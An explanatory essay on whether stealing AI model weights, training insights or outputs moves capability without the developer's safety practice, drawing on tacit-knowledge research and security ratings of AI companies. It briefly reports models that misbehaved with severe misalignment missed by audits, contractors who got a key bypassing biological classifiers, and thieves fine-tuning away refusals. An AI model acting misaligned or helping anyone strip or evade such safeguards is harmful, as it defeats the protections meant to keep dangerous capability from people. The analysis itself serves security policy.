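# Does theft of AI technology move capability without the safety practice that went with it?

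## The argument, and what there is to steal from an AI company

Theft of AI technology is the taking, without permission, of whatever makes a company's or a state's AI systems work. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, attract the most attention. People who study AI risk worry about such theft for several reasons, including rivalry between states. One argument is that theft spreads capability without the safety practice that went with it. On this view, a company's capability is largely in files, which are easy to copy. Its safety practice, meaning everything it does to keep its systems from causing harm, depends largely on people and procedures, which can be copied only poorly or not at all.

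Suppose that a company, the originator, has trained a model stronger than anything it sells and has decided not to release it. Overnight, an intruder uses an administrator's password to copy the weights to a server abroad. With enough computers, the thief can run many copies of the model around the clock and train it further on any data they choose. The originator's own copy still works, which is one reason the theft might go unnoticed for a while.

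Much of the safety practice stayed behind, though. The originator runs classifiers alongside its models, which are separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. The thief doesn't get these classifiers, the logs of how the model behaves in use, the staff who read those logs, the record of which tests went badly, or the people who debated releasing the model and decided against it. The thief does get the model's tendency to refuse certain requests, because developers train it into the weights, but a thief who can train the model further can also try to remove it.

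The break-in is made up, but unreleased models of this kind exist. In August 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed one it calls Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out on its own), and the company has no plans to release it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) judged in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its theft would be extremely bad.

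Two more of Anthropic's models illustrate how much can lie outside the weights. Customers can buy access to Fable 5, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company's document of that name, notes that the two have identical weights but that Fable 5 has classifiers that block more. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, which Anthropic keeps from general release because of its skill at attacking computer systems.

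### What the company holds

A frontier AI company builds models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Its most expensive possession is its models' weights, the numbers that training sets. The weights start out random. Software feeds the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model's predictions improve. In later stages, it rewards answers that people or other programs have judged good. The finished weights cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy.

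A thief could also take the code that trains models and serves them to customers, or the training recipe, which is the full procedure for making a model: code, data preparation, settings and the order of steps. Weights give a thief one finished model, while a recipe lets the thief make that model and perhaps its successor, after paying for a training run. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run, and some insights fit in a sentence. The company also has data, some of it written to order, which is as easy to copy as code. Its computers and staff can't be copied, but a rival with money can buy chips and hire people.

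All this is spread across many machines. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), used the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a paper with 31 authors. Each developer had a laptop and some access to the models, and relied on cloud machines and an operating system whose core alone has more than 20 million lines of code. A malicious browser plugin on one laptop could be enough to leak source code. Ladish and Heim consider people generally weaker points than the software.

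The company's work has two broad parts, building capability and safety practice. Building capability means choosing a design, preparing data, running the training and fixing it when it goes wrong. Safety practice includes training a model to refuse harmful requests, testing it for dangerous skills, placing safeguards around it, reviewing whether to release it and responding to incidents. Some safety practice is only a rule. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), Anthropic requires a 14-day wait before anyone there can use a newly trained frontier model for research. A thief with the weights could start as soon as it had machines ready.

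These two parts overlap too much to be treated as separate departments. thezvi argues that a company needs a safety department but must also count its capability researchers as largely belonging to it. Some training methods also belong to both parts. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it more useful and, usually, easier to control.

### How the technology gets out

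The most direct route is to copy the weights, either by hacking into the systems that store them or by getting physical access to the machines. The thief then has the finished model, as in the case above.

A thief can also take code or insights instead of weights. This may be much easier, since an engineer's laptop usually holds code and a chat message can hold an insight. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how companies protect their internal models. Such information is useful mainly to someone who already builds models.

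Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, requires no break-in. The thief opens accounts with the public service, sends it a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" more narrowly, in a definition quoted by thezvi, to mean systematically harvesting a model's outputs without authorisation to train a different model, while getting round controls such as regional bans. Such accusations are now common. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) recounts the allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used ChatGPT data to train its R1 model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic named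 DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, among those it accuses of copying Claude.

People disagree about whether distillation is theft. The distiller takes no files from the originator. It receives the same kind of answers as any customer and often pays for them, and AI companies themselves trained on a great deal of other people's writing without asking. On the other hand, the distiller typically breaks terms of service it agreed to, hides its identity, and gets cheaply what the originator paid a lot to develop. Mowshowitz firmly rejects the permissive view as neither moral nor practical. The label matters little here, because the argument is about what reaches the recipient, and a distilled model arrives without the originator's classifiers either way.

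The last route is through people who already have access. Employees and contractors may carry files out of the building, and contractors may also use systems they should not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a few workers at data-labelling firms who exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly. For about two weeks the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological requests, but nobody took the weights. SiliconANGLE reported that by mid-2025 OpenAI had begun to vet its staff more closely and control sensitive information more strictly.

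Rivals can also hire the originator's staff, which is usually legal. Engineers bring their judgment and habits with them, including their judgment about safety, so hiring is the route most likely to transfer safety practice along with capability.

### The argument in steps

This section states the argument explicitly because in conversation people tend to reduce it to a single sentence about dangerous technology in the wrong hands.

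1. Most of an AI company's capability exists in copyable form, as weights, code and training recipes.
2. Most of its safety practice exists in people and institutions.
3. Theft moves copyable things more easily than it moves things that people carry in their heads and habits.

C. Therefore theft widens the thief's safety gap.

The safety gap is the difference between a system's capability and the highest level of capability its holder's safety practice can handle. If a thief's staff could responsibly run last year's strongest model but now run this year's, the gap is one year of progress.

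C does not follow from 1, 2 and 3 alone. They support the claim that the stolen package contains more capability than safety practice. For the gap to widen, the package must also raise the capability of what the thief can run, and it won't if the thief already has something as good or can't get the stolen model working. For the conclusion to matter in practice, the gap must also stay open for some time, and a thief with a strong safety staff might close it in weeks. Both of these further assumptions are open to challenge.

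Each premise has a weak point. Premise 1 overlooks tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down. If running or improving a stolen model takes a lot of it, capability is harder to copy than it looks. Premise 2 overlooks that a good part of safety practice is written down, as test suites, policies, classifier code and published research, and an intruder could copy these along with the weights. Premise 3 is false if the thief also hires half the originator's safety team, although it sounds like a truism (copyable things are easy to copy).

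These objections weaken the argument less than one might expect, because it requires only that safety practice transfer less well than capability, even if it can be copied. How well each transfers depends on the thief's motives as well as the form in which the knowledge exists. An intruder with limited time on the originator's network has to choose what to take, and there is little reason to expect them to choose the incident-response manual.

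Any developer that advances quickly can outrun its own safety practice. But a developer that works its way up to a given level of capability encounters the failures of each generation of models and has at least a chance to learn from them, while a thief reaches that level without that experience. The difference shrinks if the original developer is in too much of a hurry to learn from its failures.

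The conclusion, C, does not imply that the originator is safe or that the thief is malicious. Anthropic, reviewing cybersecurity incidents in which its own models had misbehaved, conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment (a model's tendency to act against what its developers intend). A mistaken "internal use" flag also left nearly a year of traffic from its human-feedback vendors, some 133 million exchanges, without biological classifiers. An originator like this may well have a wide safety gap of its own. A government laboratory might steal a model out of fear of falling behind, fully intend to be careful with it, and still lack people who know how. The thief might even be more careful than the originator, in which case its gap still widens, though from a better starting point.

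Finally, a wider gap between capability and safety practice is not necessarily a disaster. If the thief's safety practice was already good enough for much stronger systems than it had, the thief can run a stolen one safely with some margin left.

### Where the worry comes from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raised an early version of this worry in a series of 2022 blog posts. Karnofsky compared the development of very powerful AI to a race through a minefield where a single mine endangers every runner. The hope is that the cautious developers together stay strong enough to contain the rest. Theft undermines that hope, Karnofsky reasoned, because hackers who obtain a model's weights have more or less stolen the system, and they could be much less cautious than its builders. Karnofsky therefore suggested that developers share safety techniques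 widely but keep their weights to themselves. Karnofsky still worried that even if safety added only about 10% to the effort of a project, some of the many developers might not bother with it.

Ladish and Heim, writing for people who might work in computer security, expected states to hack companies working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They argued that good security would ease the competitive pressure on those companies and make it harder for incautious actors to get AGI. They thought such security would take an extraordinary effort, noting that even the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had failed to keep its secrets.

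Karnofsky's worry is about who the thief will be. Incautious people steal, so stolen technology ends up with incautious people. The numbered argument is about what a theft transfers, and it would apply even to a thief of average caution. The two can both be true, and if they are, they add up. A thief in a hurry to catch up is likely to be careless and also lacks the originator's safety practice. But the two need different evidence. Showing that some likely thief is quite careful would answer Karnofsky's worry but would not affect premises 1 to 3.

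### How well the companies guard the weights

When the 2022 post appeared, Anthropic's security team was Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. Ladish recalled this in a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

The usual measure of such security comes from a 2024 report on protecting weights by RAND, an American research organisation. It sets out five levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a company could probably hold off. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals making opportunistic attempts with modest resources. Level 3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of the world's leading hacking organisations, which in practice are run by states, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

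On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3. Reuters, whose account appears in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed it because RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The objection is fair, since outsiders can miss defences that a company has good reason not to advertise. But it is a limited one, because Anthropic itself acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, as Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps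 Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of a Claude model. Breaking into a company falls short of stealing its weights, so the episode is better evidence about OpenAI's outer defences than about the security around its weights.

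Brianna Rosen, who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic and used to work for the US National Security Council, told the *Financial Times* that to improve, the two companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta adds that such measures could slow the development of new models, which gives a company in a close race a reason to delay them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks governments should compel the companies to do more.

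If the level 3 rating is about right, the thieves are more likely to be the intelligence services of large states than criminals. Defences at that level stop most criminals, few of whom have the computers to run a frontier model at any scale, but they do not reliably stop these services, which can get both the computers and the engineers.

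## Tacit, codified and copyable knowledge

If a foreign intelligence service copies an AI company's files, what it gains depends on how much of the company's knowledge the files contain. Scholars have studied the same question in older technologies, from baking to laser physics, and most start by distinguishing tacit from codified knowledge.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His opening example was a face. Most people can pick out a face they know from a million others, but they can't say how they do it. Police of the time had a kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness could assemble a likeness. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts Polanyi's argument that the kit conveys a face only because the witness can match each drawn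 feature against the remembered face, and that nobody can put this matching into words.

Tacit knowledge is what people or groups know and use but have not written down, and in some cases cannot, such as an engineer's sense that a training run is about to go wrong. Codified knowledge is what someone has set down in words, numbers, drawings or code, such as the script that starts the run.

Polanyi held that codified knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, because words, formulas and maps mean nothing to a person who lacks the tacit skill of reading them. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* quotes his line that the ideal of "a strictly explicit knowledge" contradicts itself. Adding instructions for the reader does not solve the problem, because the reader would need further instructions to understand those. So a thief with a perfect copy of a document still needs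 someone with the tacit skill to read it.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has spent decades among physicists, sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it tacit.

Relational tacit knowledge could be explained but is not. Its holders may want to keep it secret, or may not realise that anyone else needs it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) looked at Russian physicists' measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. The measurements were some twenty years old, and Western laboratories had tried for years to repeat them. Collins thought that experimenters could help others reproduce such findings by adding a little to their reports.

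Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how. Scientists might work out the explanation, but it would not help a child stay upright.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* explains that riding a bicycle in traffic takes both balance and knowledge of the unspoken conventions of the road. No individual decides these conventions, just as no individual decides what counts as good English. Taber (2013), reviewing the book in which Collins set out the scheme, reports that Collins sees individuals as parasites on knowledge located in society.

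Of these three kinds of tacit knowledge, relational knowledge protects the originator least, because one talkative insider or internal memo can reveal it. Somatic knowledge hardly matters when the work is done at a keyboard. Collective knowledge is the hardest to steal, because acquiring it normally takes a long time inside the group.

### The laser that nobody built from the literature

The best-known evidence on how much written information helps others reproduce a technology concerns the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. This gas laser works at ordinary air pressure, which allows much more power than earlier designs did. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how other laboratories learned to build one.

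In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two run by the government and five in universities, that had built or were building the laser. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether one worked. It was also cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

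The Canadians had published, and papers citing their first article were appearing at about thirteen a quarter. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one whose laser already worked. Some visited or telephoned, often more than once. Others sent or received staff, which accounted for four of the twelve links Collins traced. Contact with a merely well-informed person was not enough. Two interviewees described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

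One of the missing details was the position of a capacitor, a component about the size of a car battery that stores the electric charge. Collins and Thorne (2026) explain in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that a builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand this heavy object on the bench, and the laser would fail. Builders who knew a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode, which they could do without knowing the reason. This position kept the connecting lead short, and a short lead has low inductance, so it offers little opposition to a sudden surge of current.

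Experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that believed this found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

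Collins's study has limits as evidence about theft. The laboratories were competing, and they withheld some information deliberately. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but did not volunteer information, and one at the Canadian laboratory said that articles always prove you have done something but never enable anyone else to do it. A thief inside the originator's computer network can read what the originator chose not to publish. Collins also picked a new experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he admits that this makes the field untypical of science. He does not claim that no laboratory could ever succeed using only published information.

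After failing to build a laser, one British laboratory bought a finished one from a Canadian manufacturer, so it had a working laser without having learned how to build one. A thief who takes model weights is in much the same position, while one who takes a training recipe is closer to the people who were trying to build a laser from articles.

### Writing it down, or building it in

Tacit knowledge can become codified. Physicists eventually understood the trouble with the long lead and described it in print. By the time Collins published, an unusually detailed article on the laser had appeared, with scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American university laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes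 from graphite instead of aluminium.

Whether anyone writes such an article depends partly on money. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, treat codification as an activity with costs and benefits. Somebody has to work out what the experts do, put it into words and keep the text up to date, which is worthwhile only if enough people will use the result. On this view, a good deal of knowledge is tacit because nobody has had a reason to pay for writing it down. Steinmueller (2022), in *Economics of knowledge codification*, adds that the technologies of codification improve, which shifts the boundary between what is tacit and what people can codify.

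Companies can also build knowledge into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA by repeatedly taking a sample through a cycle of temperatures. When biochemists at the Californian company Cetus developed it in the 1980s, someone had to move tubes between water baths by hand and add fresh enzyme in every cycle, because the heat destroyed the last dose. Some people could make it work and others, with the same instructions, could not. Laboratories said that those who could had "golden hands". Researchers then switched to a heat-resistant enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium, and manufacturers began to sell a machine that changes the temperature automatically. By the end of the 1980s a laboratory could buy both. Together they made most of the skill of golden hands unnecessary, although nobody had ever written it down. Designing a new test still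 takes skill, but running a standard one takes little.

The stock example of a machine said to contain an expert's knowledge is a home bread maker from the Japanese company Matsushita. A member of the development team apprenticed herself to a hotel baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it, and the engineers spent a year getting a machine to do the same. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026), in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, note that critics, including Collins, have examined the claim that the baker's tacit knowledge went into the machine. The paper relies on the weaker claim that the machine carried an insight beyond the team that had it. The weaker claim is enough for a thief, who only needs the machine to make bread.

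Language models may now be making codification easier. Cho, Funk and colleagues studied this in maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and condensed the answers into three steps. Cho and colleagues gave 320 short tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to write out the experts' thinking. They then tested both sets of guidance on people who had never tutored maths, in groups of roughly 90. On a ten-point scale, novices without guidance scored 0.84 below the experts, those given the three steps scored 0.43 below, and those given GPT-4o's guidance scored about the same as the experts.

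This is impressive but narrower than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and the advantage over the experts' own account was in the warmth of the replies. The difference in their usefulness was not statistically significant. Still, the experiment shows that learners can gain more from records of what experts did, which an AI company keeps in large numbers, than from what the experts say about it.

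### Three questions inside one word

People who call knowledge codified tend to imply that it can be put into words, that it can be copied, and that whoever receives the copy can use it. All three are often true of a printed manual, so one word is enough to describe it. Other things can have some of these properties without the rest.

Suppose one engineer knows which setting keeps a long training run stable and has never told anyone. The knowledge fits in a sentence, but no one can copy it until the engineer writes it down or says it. By contrast, anyone can copy an encrypted file perfectly, but the copy is useless without the password.

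Model weights show most clearly that whether knowledge can be copied is a separate question from whether it can be explained. The weights of a model that writes good code count as codified under the definition above, because they are numbers in a file. The model's skill looks tacit by Polanyi's test, because nobody, including the people who trained it, can set out that skill as a list of rules. Copying the file preserves every digit, however the knowledge is classified.

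Whether a recipient can use a copy depends on what was copied and on the skill, staff and equipment the recipient already has. Economists call these resources the recipient's absorptive capacity for new knowledge. In the laser study, the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its initial expertise.

Using something can also mean running it, repairing it or improving it, and a recipient may manage one and not another. Recent mathematics done with AI shows the gap. In July 2026 someone working with Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and a brief calculation is enough to verify the counterexample. But Chuma and colleagues report that people who get results by prompting a model often can't answer questions about them or give talks, and that less follow-up work results, a pattern that troubles the mathematician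 Terence Tao. A thief who can run a stolen model but not make its successor is in a similar position to someone who has a correct result but can't build on it. Evidence from nuclear weapons programmes bears on how common that position is.

### Do weights contain tacit knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about whether a neural network can have tacit knowledge. Much of the argument goes back to Martin Davies, who in 1990 proposed conditions for attributing it to a network. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains them with a toy system that completes sentences about tourist sights. First, the inputs and outputs must mean something, a condition that sentences easily meet. The second condition is more demanding: one internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that express the same fact, such as every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is. A network that had memorised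 each sentence separately would fail this condition, even if its answers were just as good. Third, those inputs must share some property inside the network that sends them to the common mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks fail this last condition. A network represents a word by a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with the context. For example, "coffee" produces slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Without a shared property, nothing guarantees a shared mechanism, so Davies concluded that networks have no tacit knowledge in his sense.

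Budding replies that the condition is too strict for language models. Their early layers turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. That similarity may be enough to send similar inputs down the same path through the model. Budding cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a small part of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. When the tower was moved to Berlin, the model's other answers changed too, and it described walkers passing the Brandenburg Gate on their way there. If the model had only memorised separate sentences, those answers would not have changed together. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word.

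This seems a good reply to Davies, but it is about what happens inside a network, whereas Polanyi was writing about people, and Collins and Thorne are interested in where knowledge comes from. They recall a survey in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. One called it professionally done, but they all ignored it, for reasons that included the unfamiliar journal, the unknown author and its style. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another inside closed groups, and that language models, which learn from text, have no access to those conversations.

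Collins turned these judgements into a written list of eight items, which any model can now read, but Collins and Thorne argue that the list is still hard to apply. For example, one item concerns authors who mostly cite themselves. An index of self-citation is easy to compute, but it is hard to say where the cut-off should be, and Collins himself often cites his own work.

Collins and Thorne are less convincing when they claim that models improve because the written record improves, not because models reason better. Nobody had written down the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture before a model helped to find it. But their point about closed groups doesn't depend on that claim. If they are right about the groups, even a perfect copy of a model would lack some of the judgement of the people who made it. They count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation among people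 who already know each other, so the hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 may have reached some of that conversation too. Someone reading a stolen archive would still lack the apprenticeship. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and thinks he missed something by not having trained as a physicist first.

Chatterji and colleagues are economists and management scholars, and Chatterji is also chief economist at OpenAI, though the paper does not represent the company's views. They accept that models hold "tacit machine knowledge" and argue that what is new is how easily it can be transferred. Human tacit knowledge moves slowly from person to person, whereas a company can copy a model, distil it or train it further without anyone spelling out what it has learned. The "spiral" of their title is a cycle in which people's judgements go into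 a machine and people learn from the machine's proposals.

Their main case is NotCo, a Chilean-founded food company whose AI system, Giuseppe, proposes plant-based versions of animal products. One of its early milk recipes contained dill, and the milk came out green. The chemistry may have been promising, but any cook could see the problem. NotCo's chefs and tasters recorded their judgements and fed them back to the system, and by 2021 more than twenty chefs and food scientists were testing over a hundred recipes a month. Giuseppe eventually led the team to pineapple and cabbage, which they used in a product sold in shops across the United States. A thief who had copied Giuseppe early on would have got its ability to find combinations along with mistakes like the green milk, and would have needed their own cooks to tell the good recipes from the bad.

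### Copyable and usable

The argument about theft does not depend on whether the knowledge in weights is tacit, as Budding holds and Davies denies, because weights copy perfectly either way. Its premises should therefore not be read as a contrast between codified capability and tacit safety practice. Premise 1 says that most of an AI company's capability exists in copyable form. It should say "copyable and usable", meaning that a thief can take the capability and get it to work. Premise 2 should also distinguish copying from using, since even a copied incident-response manual does little for a thief with no team to follow it.

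Three ordinary things, set beside model weights, show how the test works.

| | Can anyone put it into words? | Can anyone copy it? | Can the thief use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe book | Yes | Yes | Only with a competent cook |
| Stolen key | There is nothing to explain | Yes, in minutes | Yes, until the owner changes the lock |
| Trained inspector | In part | No | Only by hiring or training one |
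| Model weights | No | Yes | Yes, with enough computers |

The recipe book is the most codified item in the table, but it helps a thief less than the key does because its value depends on the thief's skill. A rival bakery could use it the same afternoon, while someone who had never baked might end up telephoning the author, as the American laser builders did. Stolen training recipes are likewise more useful to a thief who already knows how to train models.

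An access key contains almost no knowledge and works for anyone who has it, so "codified" is a poor guide here. The contractors who got hold of a credential for Anthropic's Mythos Preview didn't need to understand the model to use it. Weights can also be used without that understanding, but they need a lot of hardware and, unlike a key, can't be revoked once stolen.

The inspector can walk round a factory and notice that something is off. A thief who copies the inspector's checklist gets only what the inspector could put into words. Copying years of inspection reports might give the thief more, if a model can do with them what GPT-4o did with the tutoring conversations, though advice on replying kindly to a pupil is much easier to pass on than the ability to spot a hairline crack. To get the rest, the thief has to hire the inspector or train another. Even then, the inspector is useful only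 if the factory's managers will stop the line when told to. That depends on safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people follow safety practice when it is difficult or expensive.

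## What a thief gets from weights, insights and outputs

Premise 1, as amended, is that a thief can copy most of an AI company's capability and get it to work. Whether this is true depends on what the thief takes. Someone with enough computers can use stolen weights almost at once, but algorithmic insights and a model's outputs help mainly those who already build models.

### Weights

The idea that theft moves capability without the safety practice that went with it fits weights best. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that whoever holds a frontier model's weights can run the model, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) and profit from it without doing any research.

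The research is most of the expense. DeepSeek put the computing for the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, and noted that this left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The larger figure covers many projects, so it is not the cost of V3, but it gives some idea of how much a company spends before it has a good model to steal. (DeepSeek published V3's weights, so in this case nobody had to steal them.)

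The thief does need computers to run the model. A model with two trillion weights of one byte each would be a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. But to run it at a useful speed, the thief must load the weights into the memory of specialised chips. With 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, that takes at least eleven chips joined by fast connections, plus some spare memory for the conversations in progress. A small company could afford that. Running thousands of copies day and night would take a large data centre, so the file is worth more to a state than to a criminal gang.

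The thief also needs serving software, which spreads the model over the chips and feeds it requests. Good serving software is free, but it has to match the model's architecture, the arrangement of the network's parts. The names and sizes of the blocks of numbers in the file reveal much of the architecture, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. If the design is unusual, the thief must work out the rest or steal the code too. An AI company's products also rely on a harness, software that gives the model tools, splits long tasks into steps and checks the results. Without it, the stolen model will do worse on long tasks than the company's own products, at least until the thief writes another harness. People who stress know-how think this work is harder than it sounds.

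Weights do not contain the training data, apart from passages the model has memorised. They also hold no record of failed experiments or of why the developers chose one setting over another. The thief can adapt the stolen model and use it to write training data for other models, with no risk that the developers will cut off access, but still hasn't learned how to build its successor.

### Insights

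Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count a technique as an algorithmic insight only if it is novel and materially improves AI systems. They exclude chips, raw data and finished models, as well as what everyone in the field already knows, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into its own implementation.

They sort insights by the stage at which developers use them. Insights about the main stage of training include new architectures, better ways of cleaning huge amounts of text, and laws that predict how much a model will gain from more computing power. Their leading example is the transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models. Post-training insights improve a model after that stage, usually at low cost. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they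 prefer. The remaining insights concern running a finished model, and include ways to compress the weights so that they need fewer chips and ways to build a good harness.

How easily an insight leaks depends partly on its size. One person can memorise a few lines of code, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines. It also depends on how many people need the insight for their work, because each of them could leak it. The forms in which the insight exists matter too. A training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, so a thief can steal the code or the document, or get a developer to talk. Finally, outsiders can observe some insights in the product. Once one company sold models that reason at length before answering, rivals knew that the approach worked, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

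How much a thief would want the insight also depends on how well it works on other models and machines (its transferability) and how long it stays useful and unknown to others (its shelf life). Shelf life may be a few weeks or several years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. In May 2025 they held a workshop for twenty experts in AI and security. Participants said that an idea as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal things unintentionally. They also rated several methods, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting former employees, as feasible even for an amateur with $1,000 to spend. Nobody has a count of actual thefts to check these judgements against.

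On this account, stolen weights give a thief a capability to use immediately, while a stolen insight provides part of what the thief needs to build models. The thief can use a better training method for later models and adapt it to different machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. They add that a stolen insight is worth little to someone who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to use it, unless that person sells it to someone who has them.

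Their example is RLHF. A thief who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made every later language model more usable and better aligned. The example complicates the argument that theft leaves safety behind, because developers also use RLHF to teach models to refuse harmful requests. The thief would have stolen a safety technique along with the capability, but would have chosen what to reward.

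Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that some insights are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Speaking in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought that people trying to steal them might be succeeding. He gave no example, and he was asking for more government help with security at the time.

The sum is still plausible. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the cost will pass $1 billion by 2027. A change that cuts the computing by a tenth would save $100 million on a billion-dollar run.

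### What sixteen months of methods are worth

A thief might take all of a company's methods instead of one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A rival whose methods are *m* months out of date therefore needs 2^(*m*/8) times as much computing as the company to train an equally good model.

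At one halving every eight months, a rival sixteen months behind needs four times the originator's computing. If the originator needs 10,000 chips for a training run, the rival needs 40,000 for the same length of time, or 10,000 once it has stolen every method. About thirteen of the $100 million secrets, each cutting the computing needed by a tenth, would make up the factor of four, because 0.9 to the thirteenth power is roughly a quarter. A thief who got half of them would need about twice the originator's computing.

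The eight-month figure covers progress only up to 2023. At the same event, Amodei gave a later estimate, that the cost of producing a given level of intelligence was falling about fourfold a year, or halving every six months. His estimate predates models such as M2.7, which its Chinese developer, MiniMax, says assisted in its own training, so the cost may now be falling faster. The table shows how much computing a rival needs at each rate, as a multiple of the originator's.

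| Rival's lag in methods | Halving every eight months | Halving every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 16 months | 4 times | 6.3 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 16 times |

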